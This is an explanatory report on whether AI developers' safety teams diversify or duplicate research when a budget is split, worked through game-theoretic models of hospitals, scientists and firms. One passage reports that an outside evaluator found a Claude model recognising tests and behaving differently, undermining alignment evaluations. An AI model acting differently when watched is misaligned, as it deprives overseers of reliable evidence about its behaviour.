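# Splitting or pooling a safety budget: do competing research teams diversify or duplicate?

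## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems might cause harm, through misuse or through behaviour their developers never intended, and how to prevent it. Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, fund part of this research themselves and employ several teams to do it. Each company has limited money, staff and computing power for safety, and can either give every team a share to spend as it likes or pool everything and let one manager decide how to use it. If the company divides its resources, will the teams cover different lines of research or duplicate each other's work?

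Economic theory offers both answers. Mosca's *A note on hospital financing* (2022) concludes that hospitals with their own shares of a budget tend to develop different specialities, and suggests that something similar may hold for universities. Dasgupta and Maskin's *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) concludes that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". Neither paper is about AI. Much of the disagreement stems from what a team gets for succeeding and how much a second team adds when it joins the first. A little notation is enough to state both precisely.

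### What a safety budget buys

The obvious items are salaries and compute, the processor time needed to train and run models. Anthropic's fellows programme, which pays engineers and researchers to spend four months on a safety project, gives some idea of the proportions. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month for each fellow's compute. It advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week, or roughly $16,700 a month, for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, so the two costs are about the same. Permanent staff presumably earn more, and experiments on the largest models can use far more compute.

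Access to models is harder to price. Fellows work mostly with open-source models and public interfaces, whereas a team inside the company may need an unreleased model, which requires permission. Teams also depend on engineers who keep the computing clusters running and build shared tools. All of this belongs to the pot, the fixed total of money, staff and compute that the company has to allocate. A developer that divides up the salaries but keeps control of compute and model access has split less of the pot than its organisation chart suggests. Safety teams also share compute with the rest of the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute from July 13 to 20, 2026.

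### What counts as a different approach

An approach is a distinct line of safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes many approaches, five of which are enough for this report. Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it could help with a cyberattack. Interpretability researchers look inside a model and try to work out how it represents concepts and arrives at its outputs. Work on adversarial robustness hardens a model against inputs designed to defeat its safeguards. Monitoring means watching a system while it runs and stepping in when it does something harmful. Scalable oversight research looks for ways that people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, for instance by having strong systems debate each other.

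Teams diversify when they work on different approaches, so that the whole effort does not depend on one of them, and duplicate when two or more work on the same approach. A label such as "interpretability" is too broad to identify a single approach, so two teams that share it may have little in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, covers both circuit discovery, which traces the steps of a computation through a model, and activation verbalisers, which turn a model's internal states into readable text.

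It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that teams with different labels will fail independently. A team that writes evaluations and a team that builds monitors may both rely on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Casper and colleagues point out that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its decision, so both teams could go wrong together.

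### Who decides, for what reward, and with what result

Arguments about splitting a budget often run together who decides, what the decider is rewarded for, and how many approaches end up with money.

A unit is any body that competes for or spends part of the budget, such as a hospital or a research team. Under local budgeting, the developer divides the budget among units, and each unit decides how to spend its share. Under central budgeting, the budget stays undivided, and one manager decides what to fund and where. Many arrangements fall in between. In Anthropic's fellows programme, for example, mentors pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose among them and shape the project with the mentor.

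Who controls a budget is separate from what they are rewarded for, but changing the first can easily change the second by accident. In Mosca's hospital model, a hospital with its own share of the budget tries to attract as many new patients as it can, while a State that holds the whole budget tries to minimise its own spending plus the costs and discomfort of the patients. Both the decider and the aim change between the two systems, so a difference in the outcome could come from either. Other combinations are possible. For example, teams could control their own money but earn bonuses only for the overall safety of the company's models, or a central manager could care mostly about results that look good at a product launch.

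For research teams the reward is credit, meaning recognition, promotion, publication or a larger budget next time. Dasgupta and Maskin use a small example to explain why credit matters. Two teams attack one problem. Leaving costs aside, society is equally well off whether either team succeeds alone or both succeed, because the problem is solved each time. But when the winner takes everything, the first team would much rather succeed alone than succeed alongside its rival or watch the rival win. A developer that wants a safe model is in society's position, and its teams are in the competitors' position unless it rewards them for something other than winning.

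The number of approaches funded is a result of the funding decisions, and we cannot infer from it who made them. A central manager can put the whole budget into one approach or spread it over ten, and so can independent teams.

### Equilibrium

When a team's best choice depends on what other teams choose, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose two teams each have enough money for one approach, and assume for now that research always succeeds. Success on approach A brings 10 points of credit, and approach B brings 6. Teams that pick the same approach split its credit equally. In each cell below, team 1's credit comes first.

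| | Team 2 picks A | Team 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Team 1 picks A** | 5, 5 | 10, 6 |
| **Team 1 picks B** | 6, 10 | 3, 3 |

If both teams work on A, team 1 earns 5 and could earn 6 by moving to B, so this is not an equilibrium. If team 1 works on A and team 2 works on B, team 1 would fall from 10 to 3 by moving, and team 2 would fall from 6 to 5. Neither team gains by moving, so this is an equilibrium. Team 1 on B and team 2 on A is also an equilibrium, for the same reason.

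If the credit for B falls from 6 to 4, the prediction reverses. A team that leaves A now drops from 5 points to 4, so both teams stay, even though they would earn a total of 14 points by separating and earn only 10 together. An equilibrium is a forecast of what self-interested teams will do, and the outcome it describes can be poor for the teams as well as for whoever pays them.

The forecast can also be incomplete. The original table has two equilibria in which the teams diversify, but the payoffs don't determine which team takes the less rewarding approach. If the teams choose simultaneously without talking, a third equilibrium is possible, in which each randomly chooses A with probability 7/8. They then choose the same approach about 78% of the time.

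### How much a second team adds

Real research often fails, and that is the main reason to consider paying for the same thing twice. Let p be the chance that one team working on an approach succeeds, and let q be the chance that at least one of two teams on that approach succeeds. (The letters are those of Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, a model of how researchers distribute themselves over open problems.) The second team raises the chance of success by q − p. Dividing that by what the first team brought gives the second-attempt value:

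k = (q − p)/p

If k is 0, the second team adds nothing. If k is 1, it adds as much as the first did.

What determines k is largely whether the two teams fail for the same reasons. The correlation of attempts, written ρ, measures how far two teams on the same approach succeed or fail together, from 0 when their results are independent to 1 when they always share the same fate. Assume that both teams have the same p and that neither helps nor hinders the other. The standard definition of correlation for two such attempts is

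ρ = (P(both succeed) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

and rearranging it gives P(both succeed) = p² + ρp(1 − p). The table of joint outcomes in Dasgupta and Maskin reduces to the same expression when the teams are equally good. To get the chance that at least one team succeeds, add the two separate chances and subtract the double success, which the sum counts twice:

q = 2p − p² − ρp(1 − p) = p + p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

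Subtract p, divide by p, and what remains is

k = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)

The second team helps only when the first one fails, which gives the factor 1 − p, and only to the extent that its outcome is independent of the first team's, which gives the factor 1 − ρ.

Suppose an approach has an even chance of success, p = 0.5. If the attempts are independent, a second team raises the overall chance to q = 0.75, and k is 0.5. If the teams always fail together, q stays at 0.5, so the developer gains nothing by paying for the second team.

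The formula also implies that, for a given ρ, k is highest for the approaches least likely to succeed, which may run against a manager's instincts. If attempts are independent, a second team adds 90% as much to the chance of success as the first when p = 0.1, but only 10% as much when p = 0.9. The absolute gain is largest at p = 0.5, where a second independent team adds 25 percentage points, compared with 9 at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9.

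Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that q − p is smaller than p, so k is below 1, and they allow for correlation between researchers. They reason in part that rivals often have to go through the same intermediate steps while keeping their results secret from one another, so doubling the number of researchers does not usually double the speed of discovery. An obstacle at one of those steps would presumably stop both teams.

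In AI safety, one example of the common obstacle is that some models can now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently because of it. Casper and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much of this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A second team using the same style of test, however able, would probably have had the same problem, so ρ would be close to 1 and k close to 0.

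The correlation between different approaches can even be negative. Dasgupta and Maskin mention problems in basic research that have a single right method which nobody can identify in advance. If two teams try different methods, at most one can succeed. When each has chance p, their combined chance is 2p, which is higher than two independent attempts on one method could give.

### When duplication is waste

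Dasgupta and Maskin write that "parallelism need not imply waste". A second attempt can succeed where the first fails. Duplication is wasteful when the second team would add more by working on something else.

Suppose success on approach A is worth V to the developer, success on approach B is worth W, and a first team has the same chance p of succeeding on either. One team is already on A. A second team adds kpV if it joins A and pW if it starts on B, so it should join A only if kV is greater than W. Hopenhayn and Squintani derive this condition in terms of p and q. In the even-chance case with independent attempts, k is 0.5, so the second team should join A only if success on A is worth more than twice as much as success on B. If the attempts are fully correlated, it should never join A. The calculation assumes that success on B is worth just as much whether or not A succeeds, which is doubtful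 when the two approaches are alternative ways of preventing the same harm.

It also takes the size of the teams as given, but splitting a fixed budget makes each team smaller. Two teams on half the money each may have a much lower p than one team on all of it, most clearly when an experiment needs a minimum amount of compute to show anything. Dasgupta and Maskin allow that a single project is the better choice if the returns to scale are strong enough.

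Waste is also hard to spot from the outside. The sociologist Robert Merton collected what he called multiples, cases in which separate researchers made essentially the same discovery. Dasgupta and Maskin observe that such records understate how much effort overlapped, because they leave out everyone who tried the same thing and failed. But a multiple does not prove that anyone made a mistake, since a sensible plan can put two teams on one hard problem, and sometimes both will solve it.

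Because q counts only whether somebody succeeds, it leaves out one benefit of duplication, which is confirming that the success is real. Dasgupta and Maskin leave the independent confirmation of a discovery out of their model, as "a different matter altogether", but a safety team cannot leave it out so easily. A team that reports that a model lacks some dangerous capability may have failed to find it. If a second team repeats the work and reaches the same conclusion, it has discovered nothing new, but the developer has better grounds for releasing the model. Correlation limits this benefit too, because a replication that reuses the first team's data and test questions will tend to repeat the first team's errors.

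## The case that competing units will choose different work

A unit that joins a rival on the same work has to share the reward. If other work is nearly as rewarding and nobody is doing it, the unit earns more by choosing that work, so units can spread out without a manager telling them to. Economists have made this argument about hospitals and companies, and philosophers of science have made it about researchers. The argument holds only under conditions that are easy to overlook, and it predicts less diversity than one might expect.

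### Hospitals competing for patients

Mosca imagines a State made up of districts, each with one hospital. Every hospital has every type of ward, all at the same basic level. Some patients need better care than a basic ward offers and would leave the State to get it. A hospital can win these patients by raising the ward they need to excellence. Mosca calls them the "new market" and groups them by the ward they need.

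Under local budgeting, each hospital's share of the budget is enough to make one ward excellent. The hospitals choose their wards simultaneously, and each wants as many new patients as possible. If only one hospital chooses a ward, it gets all the new patients that ward attracts. If several choose the same ward, they divide those patients in proportion to the populations of their districts.

Mosca's first example has two hospitals and two types of ward. One type would attract 1,000 patients and the other 400. A quarter of the population lives in the small hospital's district and three quarters in the large hospital's. Each cell below gives the small hospital's patients first.

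| | Large hospital picks the 1,000 group | Large hospital picks the 400 group |
|---|---|---|
| **Small hospital picks the 1,000 group** | 250, 750 | 1,000, 400 |
| **Small hospital picks the 400 group** | 400, 1,000 | 100, 300 |

The large hospital does better with the group of 1,000 whatever the small hospital does. If the small hospital also chooses that group, the large one gets 750 patients by choosing it and 400 by choosing the other. If the small hospital chooses the group of 400, the large one gets 1,000 patients by choosing the larger group and 300 by sharing the smaller one. The small hospital therefore chooses the group of 400, because it can expect all 400 patients there but only 250 if it shares the larger group. This is the only equilibrium, and all 1,400 patients get an excellent ward inside the State.

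Mosca also finds a single equilibrium with different wards, but reverses the assignment, giving the ward with 1,000 patients to the small hospital. That arrangement would not last, because the large hospital could switch wards and go from 400 patients to 750. The error doesn't change the conclusion about diversification, but it obscures the fact that the hospital with the weaker claim on a shared group is the one that has to move.

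In the second example, the smaller group has only 4 patients. The large hospital still prefers the group of 1,000, whatever the small hospital chooses. The small hospital gets 250 patients by sharing that group and would get 4 by leaving, so it stays. (If both chose the group of 4, the small hospital would get 1 patient and the large one 3.) Both hospitals make the same ward excellent, and the 4 patients go elsewhere. The small hospital's ward brings no extra patients into the State; it takes 250 from the large hospital, though some of them may have a shorter journey.

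Hospitals with more money can overlap and diversify at the same time. Mosca borrows an example from Westhoff and colleagues (2012) in which two hospitals compete for sportspeople (22% of the market), women (46%) and children (32%), and each can afford to equip itself for two groups. In equilibrium, both cater for women. One adds sportspeople and gets 45% of the market, and the other adds children and gets 55%.

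### When the hospitals differ

Mosca's Proposition 1 generalizes the two examples. If the districts are similar in size, and so are the patient groups, then there is no equilibrium in which every hospital chooses the same ward, and there is at least one in which they choose different wards. Mosca thinks the condition is plausible because officials generally draw up districts and types of ward in a balanced way.

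Mosca expresses "similar size" as an inequality that divides a shared group by a hospital's share of the population, although the numbers in the examples come from multiplying. As printed, the inequality requires every group to be larger than the smallest result of dividing any group by any share. This is impossible, because the smallest group would have to be larger than itself divided by a fraction. In the first example, 400 would have to exceed 533, so the condition fails even though the hospitals diversify.

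Multiplying instead makes the inequality true in every case, since a group is always larger than a fraction of itself. That includes the second example, where 4 exceeds 1, yet both hospitals choose the same ward. So the proposition is false when the formula is repaired in this obvious way.

The right condition is not hard to find. Suppose every hospital has chosen the ward with the largest group. The hospital with the smallest district has the most to gain by leaving, and the best place for it to go is the second-largest group. Call the largest group P₁, the second-largest P₂ and the smallest district's share of the population a. The hospitals do not all choose the same ward exactly when

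P₂ > a × P₁

In the first example, 400 is more than 250, so the hospitals choose different wards. In the second, 4 is less than 250, so they don't. The hospitals also can't all settle on any other ward, because any one of them could then switch and have the largest group to itself. Mosca's explanation in words is closer to this condition than the formula is, since it compares each group with a district's part of *another* group. With the corrected condition, the first half of Mosca's proof works.

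Mosca writes out the proof only for two hospitals and two wards. With more hospitals or wards, one also has to show that the hospitals eventually stop moving. Assume that hospitals on the same ward still divide its patients in proportion to population, and define the crowding of a ward as the combined population share of its hospitals divided by the size of its patient group. A hospital gains by moving only if its new ward, after it arrives, is less crowded than its old ward was before it left. Each move therefore lowers the crowding of the ward it leaves without making any other ward as crowded as that one was. If the hospitals move one at a time, they can never return to an earlier arrangement, and since there are finitely many arrangements, they must eventually stop.

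Similar sizes are not enough, however. If the two hospitals in the first example had equal districts, each would get 500 patients by sharing the large group and 400 by leaving it, so both would stay. The patient groups are unchanged and the districts are more alike, which by Mosca's reasoning should have made diversification more likely. Unequal shares encourage diversification because one hospital then has little to lose by going elsewhere.

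Having more units also makes diversification more likely. When n equal units share a prize, each gets 1/n of it, so one of them gains by switching to the second-largest prize if that prize is worth more than 1/n of the largest. With two equal units, the second prize must be worth more than half the first, which is why the two research teams separated when the prizes were 10 and 6 but stayed together when they were 10 and 4. With ten equal units, it only has to be worth more than a tenth. If the shares are unequal, the smallest is below 1/n, so the second prize can be smaller still.

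### Ten units and three prizes

The condition rules out only the case in which every unit does the same thing, so most of them could still do the same thing.

Suppose a developer gives ten research teams equal budgets. Each team chooses one of three approaches, worth 60, 30 and 10 points of credit. Research always succeeds, and teams on the same approach split the credit equally. The teams settle with six on the 60-point approach, three on the 30-point approach and one on the 10-point approach, so every team earns 10 points. A team that moved would earn only 8.6 as the seventh on the 60-point approach, 7.5 as the fourth on the 30-point approach, or 5 as the second on the 10-point approach.

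The 6-3-1 split is the only stable way to divide the ten teams. Any other split puts more teams on one approach and fewer on another. A team on the overcrowded approach earns less than 10 points and would earn at least 10 by moving to the neglected one.

The ten teams cover all three approaches, which is better for the developer than having them all work on the most fashionable one. But six teams are doing the same work, and because research always succeeds in this example, five of the six add nothing. In real research, some of those five might be worth having in case others fail. The split doesn't reflect that, because it depends entirely on the credit attached to each approach. If the developer values the three approaches equally but the outside world gives them credit of 60, 30 and 10, the teams will still divide 6-3-1.

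Coverage can also disappear suddenly. If the third approach brings 8 points instead of 10, nobody works on it. Its team joins the 60-point approach instead, where seven teams now earn 8.6 each. The three teams on the 30-point approach still earn 10 each, so no team would gain by switching to the third.

### Scientists competing for a prize

Philosophers of science made this argument before Mosca. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asks how a community of scientists should divide itself among rival methods, and whether selfish scientists might do this better than selfless ones. In his main example, chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays. But if every chemist therefore chooses X-rays, nobody builds models, and the problem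 stays unsolved if only model-building can solve it.

Now suppose the chemists want to win a prize that goes to whoever finds the structure. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of the prize is therefore the chance that the method succeeds divided by the number of people using it. As more chemists use X-rays, each X-ray user's chance of the prize falls, until some would have a better chance by switching to models.

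To see where the switching stops, Kitcher needs to say how a method's chance of success grows with the number of people working on it. One of his formulas is

p(1 − e^(−rn))

where n is the number of chemists, p is the highest chance the method can reach however many people join, and r is how quickly it responds to extra effort. (Kitcher writes k for r, but k already stands for second-attempt value.) If both methods respond quickly, the chemists end up dividing roughly in proportion to p. That is the rule behind the 6-3-1 split, with chances of success in place of points.

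Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and r is 0.1, so that thirty people bring a method to 95% of its potential. If the chemists are all seeking the prize, about 68 settle on X-rays and 32 on models. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work, so the two chances add up, and the community has an 88.7% chance of finding the structure. That is almost as good as the best possible split, with about 53 on X-rays, which would give 89.4%. If all 100 used X-rays, the chance would be 60%.

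The result is weaker when methods respond slowly. With r at 0.02, ten people bring a method to only 18% of its potential. The prize-seekers settle at about 91 on X-rays and 9 on models, whereas the best split is about 67 to 33. Their chance of success is 55%, compared with 59% at the best split and 52% if everyone uses X-rays. An extra colleague on a slow method dilutes each chemist's claim to the prize but also noticeably raises the method's chance of working, so chemists have less reason to leave a crowded method.

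Kitcher's second formula describes methods that need a critical mass. A few people achieve almost nothing, then progress speeds up as more join, and then it levels off. In this case, prize-seekers can all stay on one method even when a split would be better for the community. Suppose each method needs thirty chemists to reach its full potential, the other numbers are as before, and all 100 chemists are using X-rays. Each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to model-building alone would have a chance of about 0.1%, so nobody switches, even though a split of 67 to 33 would be stable once they reached it and would give the community a 90% chance of success.

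His remedy is to let laboratory directors move whole groups. If ten of these chemists switch together, each has a chance of nearly 0.8%, which is better than if they stay. So when a budget is split, each unit has to be big enough to open up an approach by itself. Dividing the same money into smaller shares adds competitors, which encourages diversification, but it may leave each unit too small to be the first to try a new approach.

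Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) applies similar reasoning to a real institution. The priority rule gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, explain how the rule spreads scientists across research programmes in Strevens's model. Scientists weigh a programme's chance of success against the credit they can expect if it succeeds, so the more promising programmes attract more of them without attracting everyone. Strevens thinks the rule suits science because a second success usually adds little to the first. A rule that rewarded effort or talent would give scientists much less reason to leave a crowded programme.

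A race has one winner, whereas Mosca's hospitals share their patients, but this difference doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the average reward. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model a race in which each scientist's chance of winning is proportional to their scientific capital, meaning their ability and resources. The expected prize is therefore divided in proportion to capital, just as Mosca's patients are divided in proportion to population. In one example, three scholars with capital of 10, 5 and 4 are deciding whether to try to decode some ancient symbols. Starting work has a fixed cost, and the prize is large enough to support only two of them. If the two strongest enter, the third expects to lose by joining and carries on with other research. But there is also an equilibrium in which the strongest and the weakest enter, and Bergstrom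 and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees an efficient outcome.

Kitcher's model assumes that chemists know how promising each method is, how it responds to effort and how many people are already using it. He concedes that this is an idealisation, but replies that scientists do have a rough sense of when too many people are using a method. In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated scientists under weaker versions of Kitcher's and Strevens's assumptions. They found that the predictions no longer held, and that under some conditions they reversed. Whether people competing for credit spread out across methods therefore depends on the assumptions.

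Another difficulty is that credit may depend on a scientist's connections. Rubin and Schneider simulated two scientists in a network independently making the same discovery, with each colleague crediting whichever discoverer the news reached them from. Well-connected scientists tended to get the recognition. When a historically excluded group had entered the network later, members of the established group won 42.3% of contests against them and lost 16.7%, with the rest tied, although neither group was better at research. Such lopsided credit might encourage less connected scientists to work on something else, as the small hospital did, whether or not they would be more useful there.

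The priority rule also discourages replication, a kind of duplication that a safety team may need. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that Kitcher and Strevens assume findings can be replicated, while the rule they defend gives scientists little reason to replicate them. If the first team to report that a model is safe gets all the credit, a second team has an incentive to look for a new question instead of checking the report.

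### Companies competing for customers

*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) makes the most careful economic case that competition increases variety. It opens with the proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the US Department of Justice blocked in 1998. The merger would have cut the Department of Defense's suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems from three to two. The government paid for most of the research, so the main worry was that fewer firms would try fewer approaches.

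In his model, identical companies choose which research projects to pursue. The projects look equally promising but differ in cost, and only one will work. Every company that pursued the right project gets the innovation, and those companies then compete for customers. Cheap projects draw more rivals, so a company that succeeds with one will probably have to share the market. In equilibrium, many companies pursue the cheapest projects, fewer pursue more expensive ones, and none pursue the most expensive.

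*Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024) works through a version with two companies. Suppose each company earns 3 if neither has the innovation and 4 if both do. If only one has it, that company earns 9 and the other earns nothing. Success on a project that the rival has ignored is then worth 6, the difference between 9 and 3. Success on a project that the rival is also pursuing is worth 4, since the company would otherwise earn nothing. Both companies therefore pursue projects whose cost, divided by the chance of success, is below 4. Only one company pursues each project between 4 and 6, and neither pursues any above 6.

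Now suppose competition is fiercer, so that each company earns 1 if neither innovates and 2 if both do. Succeeding alone is then worth 8 and matching the rival 2. Between them, the companies will pursue projects costing up to 8, but they will duplicate only those costing less than 2. They therefore pursue a greater variety of projects with less duplication, which is Letina's general result for any change that makes competition more intense.

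Letina finds that a merger reduces both variety and duplication, or leaves them unchanged. There are fewer companies to overlap, and each earns more without innovating, so it has less to gain from an expensive project that its rivals have ignored. For a developer, reducing the number of teams and reducing the rivalry between them therefore have opposite effects on duplication. In a related model, Gilbert's *Competition, Mergers, and R&D Diversity* finds that mergers often reduce diversity, but not always, and that the effect shrinks quickly as the number of rivals grows.

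Even with more variety than before, companies may still try too few approaches. They always do in a large class of the markets Letina considers, where companies sell the same product and look for cheaper ways to make it. He recommends subsidizing projects that are expensive to develop and have a high potential payoff.

Letina's main model also assumes that companies have unlimited budgets, which seriously limits its use for dividing a fixed budget. Brunner and colleagues give each company a limited budget and let it borrow more at interest. In their model, if two companies pool their research money and share their discoveries but still compete for customers, they stop duplicating projects and free money for projects that neither would have tried. If competition for customers is weak, pooling always makes the innovation more likely. If competition is stronger, pooling helps only when borrowing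 is expensive enough and the joint budget more than covers every project that the two companies would have pursued between them. Research teams inside a developer usually cannot borrow at all, so a team that wants to try a new approach has to give up something it is already doing.

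## The case that competing units will crowd into the same work

When research always succeeded, two teams facing prizes of 10 points for approach A and 6 for approach B chose different approaches. Now suppose each team has an independent 50% chance of success. If both work on A, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, so together they can expect 7.5 points, or 3.75 each. A team that switched to B would face no competition for the 6 points but would win them only half the time, for an expected 3. Both teams therefore stay on A, and the developer gets an expected 7.5 points instead of the 8 it would get by assigning one team to each approach.

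The prizes are the same as before, but a rival who often fails takes less of the credit, so a team has less reason to avoid competing with one.

### What rivals want and what a planner wants

Hopenhayn and Squintani put this choice in general form. Two researchers face two open problems, one worth zH and the other a smaller amount, zL. As before, p is the chance that one researcher solves a problem, and q is the chance that at least one of two does. Researchers on the same problem each expect half its value, as in a race that either is equally likely to win. If one is already working on the valuable problem, the other joins when

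q·zH/2 ≥ p·zL

A planner applies the earlier test for wasteful duplication and puts both researchers there only when

(q − p)·zH ≥ p·zL

The newcomer counts half of what the two teams can achieve together, while the planner counts only what the newcomer adds. The difference, (p − q/2)·zH, is what the other team loses. In the example above, a team alone on A expects 5 points, and a second team's arrival cuts that to 3.75. So 1.25 of the newcomer's 3.75 points come from its rival, and only 2.5 are new.

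Since q = p(1 + k), where k is the second-attempt value, rivals crowd onto the valuable problem when zL/zH is at most (1 + k)/2. The planner's threshold is k, which is lower because k is below 1. Rivals therefore crowd whenever the planner would want them to, and also when the ratio lies between k and (1 + k)/2.

With independent attempts, k is 1 − p, which gives these values:

| Chance of success, p | Rivals crowd if zL/zH is at most | A planner would if it is at most | Most a planner could gain by separating rivals who crowd |
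|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |

On very hard problems, rivals nearly always crowd into the same work, but a planner would nearly always make the same choice. As success becomes more likely, rivals crowd less often but waste more when they do. Correlation between the teams' results increases the waste. If two teams always succeed or fail together, the second adds nothing but still collects half the credit. In that case k is 0, and the thresholds in the bottom row apply however hard the problem is.

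The bottom row also describes Mosca's hospital game with equal districts. An excellent ward always attracts its patients, so p is 1 and k is 0, and both hospitals choose the larger group when the smaller group is at most half as large. The cases for diversification and for crowding therefore use the same formula with different inputs. Mosca assumes groups of similar size and investments that always work, while Hopenhayn and Squintani consider uncertain research on problems of very unequal value.

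Adding teams also does less to spread them across problems when success is uncertain. If research always succeeds, one of ten equal teams will leave the top problem once the second is worth just over a tenth as much. If each team instead has an independent 10% chance of success, all ten stay on the top problem until the second is worth about 65% as much. A planner would move the tenth team once the second is worth 39% as much.

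### Teams that can divide their money

A research team can split its share of the budget among several approaches. In *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (Sonin, Gaitsgori and Malinovsky, 2026), each player can spread a fixed budget over several projects. Each extra dollar in a project brings in less than the one before, and players divide a project's return in proportion to what they spent on it.

To see what their formulas imply, suppose a developer has $2 million to spend on two approaches. Spending $y million on approach A returns 4y/(1 + y), while spending the same amount on approach B returns y/(1 + y). A manager who controls all the money does best by putting about $1.67 million into A and $0.33 million into B. Two teams with $1 million each put about 97% of their money into A. If three or more teams split the $2 million equally, B gets nothing.

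The losses in this example are small. The manager's allocation returns about 2% more than two teams' and 3% more than three teams'. But adding teams reduces diversity here, whereas adding hospitals increased it. Each new hospital brought in another ward's worth of money, while here the total is fixed and each team's share shrinks. Extra spending on A lowers the return on every dollar already there. The manager bears that whole loss, but a team with a third of the money bears only the part that falls on its own dollars.

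Team size also has a different effect when players can divide their money. In Mosca's game, the small hospital gave up the popular ward because each hospital could afford only one. In one of Sonin and colleagues' examples, four players have budgets of 15, 14, 3 and 1. The two largest fund all five projects, the next funds four, and the smallest funds only the best three. Rich players spend enough on the best projects to lower the returns there, so they also fund others, while the poorest have no need to.

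Sonin and colleagues also show that an organiser can correct the allocation by charging each player for the amount its spending takes from the others. A player then gains from a change only if the group gains, and the equilibrium is the planner's optimum. They leave open how large the loss can be without such a charge.

### Good problems, tackled too soon

With many researchers and many problems, Hopenhayn and Squintani find the same bias. Researchers keep joining a problem until the average reward is the same on every problem that anyone works on. A planner would instead equalise what the last researcher adds to each. The total number of researchers is fixed, so the bias affects only how they are divided, with too many on "hot" problems and too few on the rest. A problem can be hot because it is valuable or because it is easy. If all problems were worth the same, researchers would crowd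 onto the easiest.

The bias arises only if each extra researcher's contribution falls relative to the average as more researchers join. This happens in the standard model of a patent race, in which researchers make discoveries independently at a constant rate. Under competition, the number of researchers on a problem rises linearly with the problem's value, whereas in the best allocation it rises with the square root of that value. Suppose two problems are worth four and nine times as much as the least valuable one that anyone works on. Competition puts about 2.7 times as many researchers on the more valuable problem as on the other, while a planner would put twice as many.

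To estimate the loss, Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that the values of problems follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are worth far more than the rest. They also assume that researchers earn the full social value of what they discover and that nobody moves to a new problem after finishing one. Under these assumptions, the best allocation is worth at most about 20% more than the one competing researchers choose. The gap almost disappears if values are much more unequal or much more equal than at that maximum.

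Letting researchers move on to new problems adds another reason for crowding. Hopenhayn and Squintani give a two-period example with one problem worth 3 (zH) and another worth 1 (zL). A researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8 (p), and two working together solve it with probability 1/2 (q). Over a single period, a planner would be indifferent between putting both researchers on the more valuable problem and separating them, because the expected value is 1.5 either way. If they can spend a second period on whatever is still unsolved, separating them at the start is worth about 2.55 and putting them together is worth 2.5. Separating them is worth more because the more valuable problem is then more likely to remain for a second attempt.

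Both rivals still start on the valuable problem, because a researcher who joins the other there expects 1.25 over the two periods, compared with about 0.90 from starting on the lesser one. Both benefit from having better problems left over, so each considers only half of that benefit when choosing. In a large field, each would consider almost none of it. This is why Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that competitors solve good problems too soon.

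Switching to a new problem also costs money. When someone solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to start again elsewhere, so each person who joins makes that cost more likely for the others. As new problems keep arriving, these costs can eventually use up most of the value of the research. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's rough calculation, based on published estimates of what patents are worth, competition achieved about 28% of the best possible value when the switching cost was 1 million. The figure fell to about 17% as the cost approached zero, because cheaper moves attracted larger crowds.

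These losses are far larger than 20%, but they depend on certain assumptions. If researchers can switch problems completely freely, the bias disappears, because everyone works on the best remaining problem, as a planner would want. The argument for patience also assumes that a problem will still be worth solving later. A safety team that must test a model before its release cannot leave the most important test until after the release.

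*Distributional Competition* (2026) also concludes that rivals make breakthroughs earlier than a planner would choose, but in its model, firms can spend more to work faster. Teams with fixed budgets can speed up work on one problem only by neglecting another.

Hopenhayn and Squintani attribute the failure to the lack of an owner for each unsolved problem. A patent rewards the person who solves the problem but doesn't limit how many people try. An owner who had to pay for each researcher would stop hiring when the next one added too little. They suspect that academic careers make the crowding worse by drawing people towards a few high-profile breakthroughs.

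### Different routes to one goal

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, researchers choose among separate problems, each with its own value. In Dasgupta and Maskin's, teams choose among different ways of solving the same problem. Only the best result is useful to society, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward.

A numerical example shows why such teams might choose methods that are too similar. Suppose two teams use a conventional method that gives each a 50% chance of success. Their results are correlated (ρ = 0.8), so the chance that at least one succeeds is only 55%. The prize is worth 1, and they split it if both succeed, so each expects 0.275. If one team switched to an unusual method with a 30% chance of success, independent of the other team's result, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise to 65%.

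The team doesn't switch, because its expected reward would fall from 0.275 to 0.225. Its rival's would rise from 0.275 to 0.425, since the rival would more often succeed alone. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that a team that moves away from its rival benefits the rival without being compensated.

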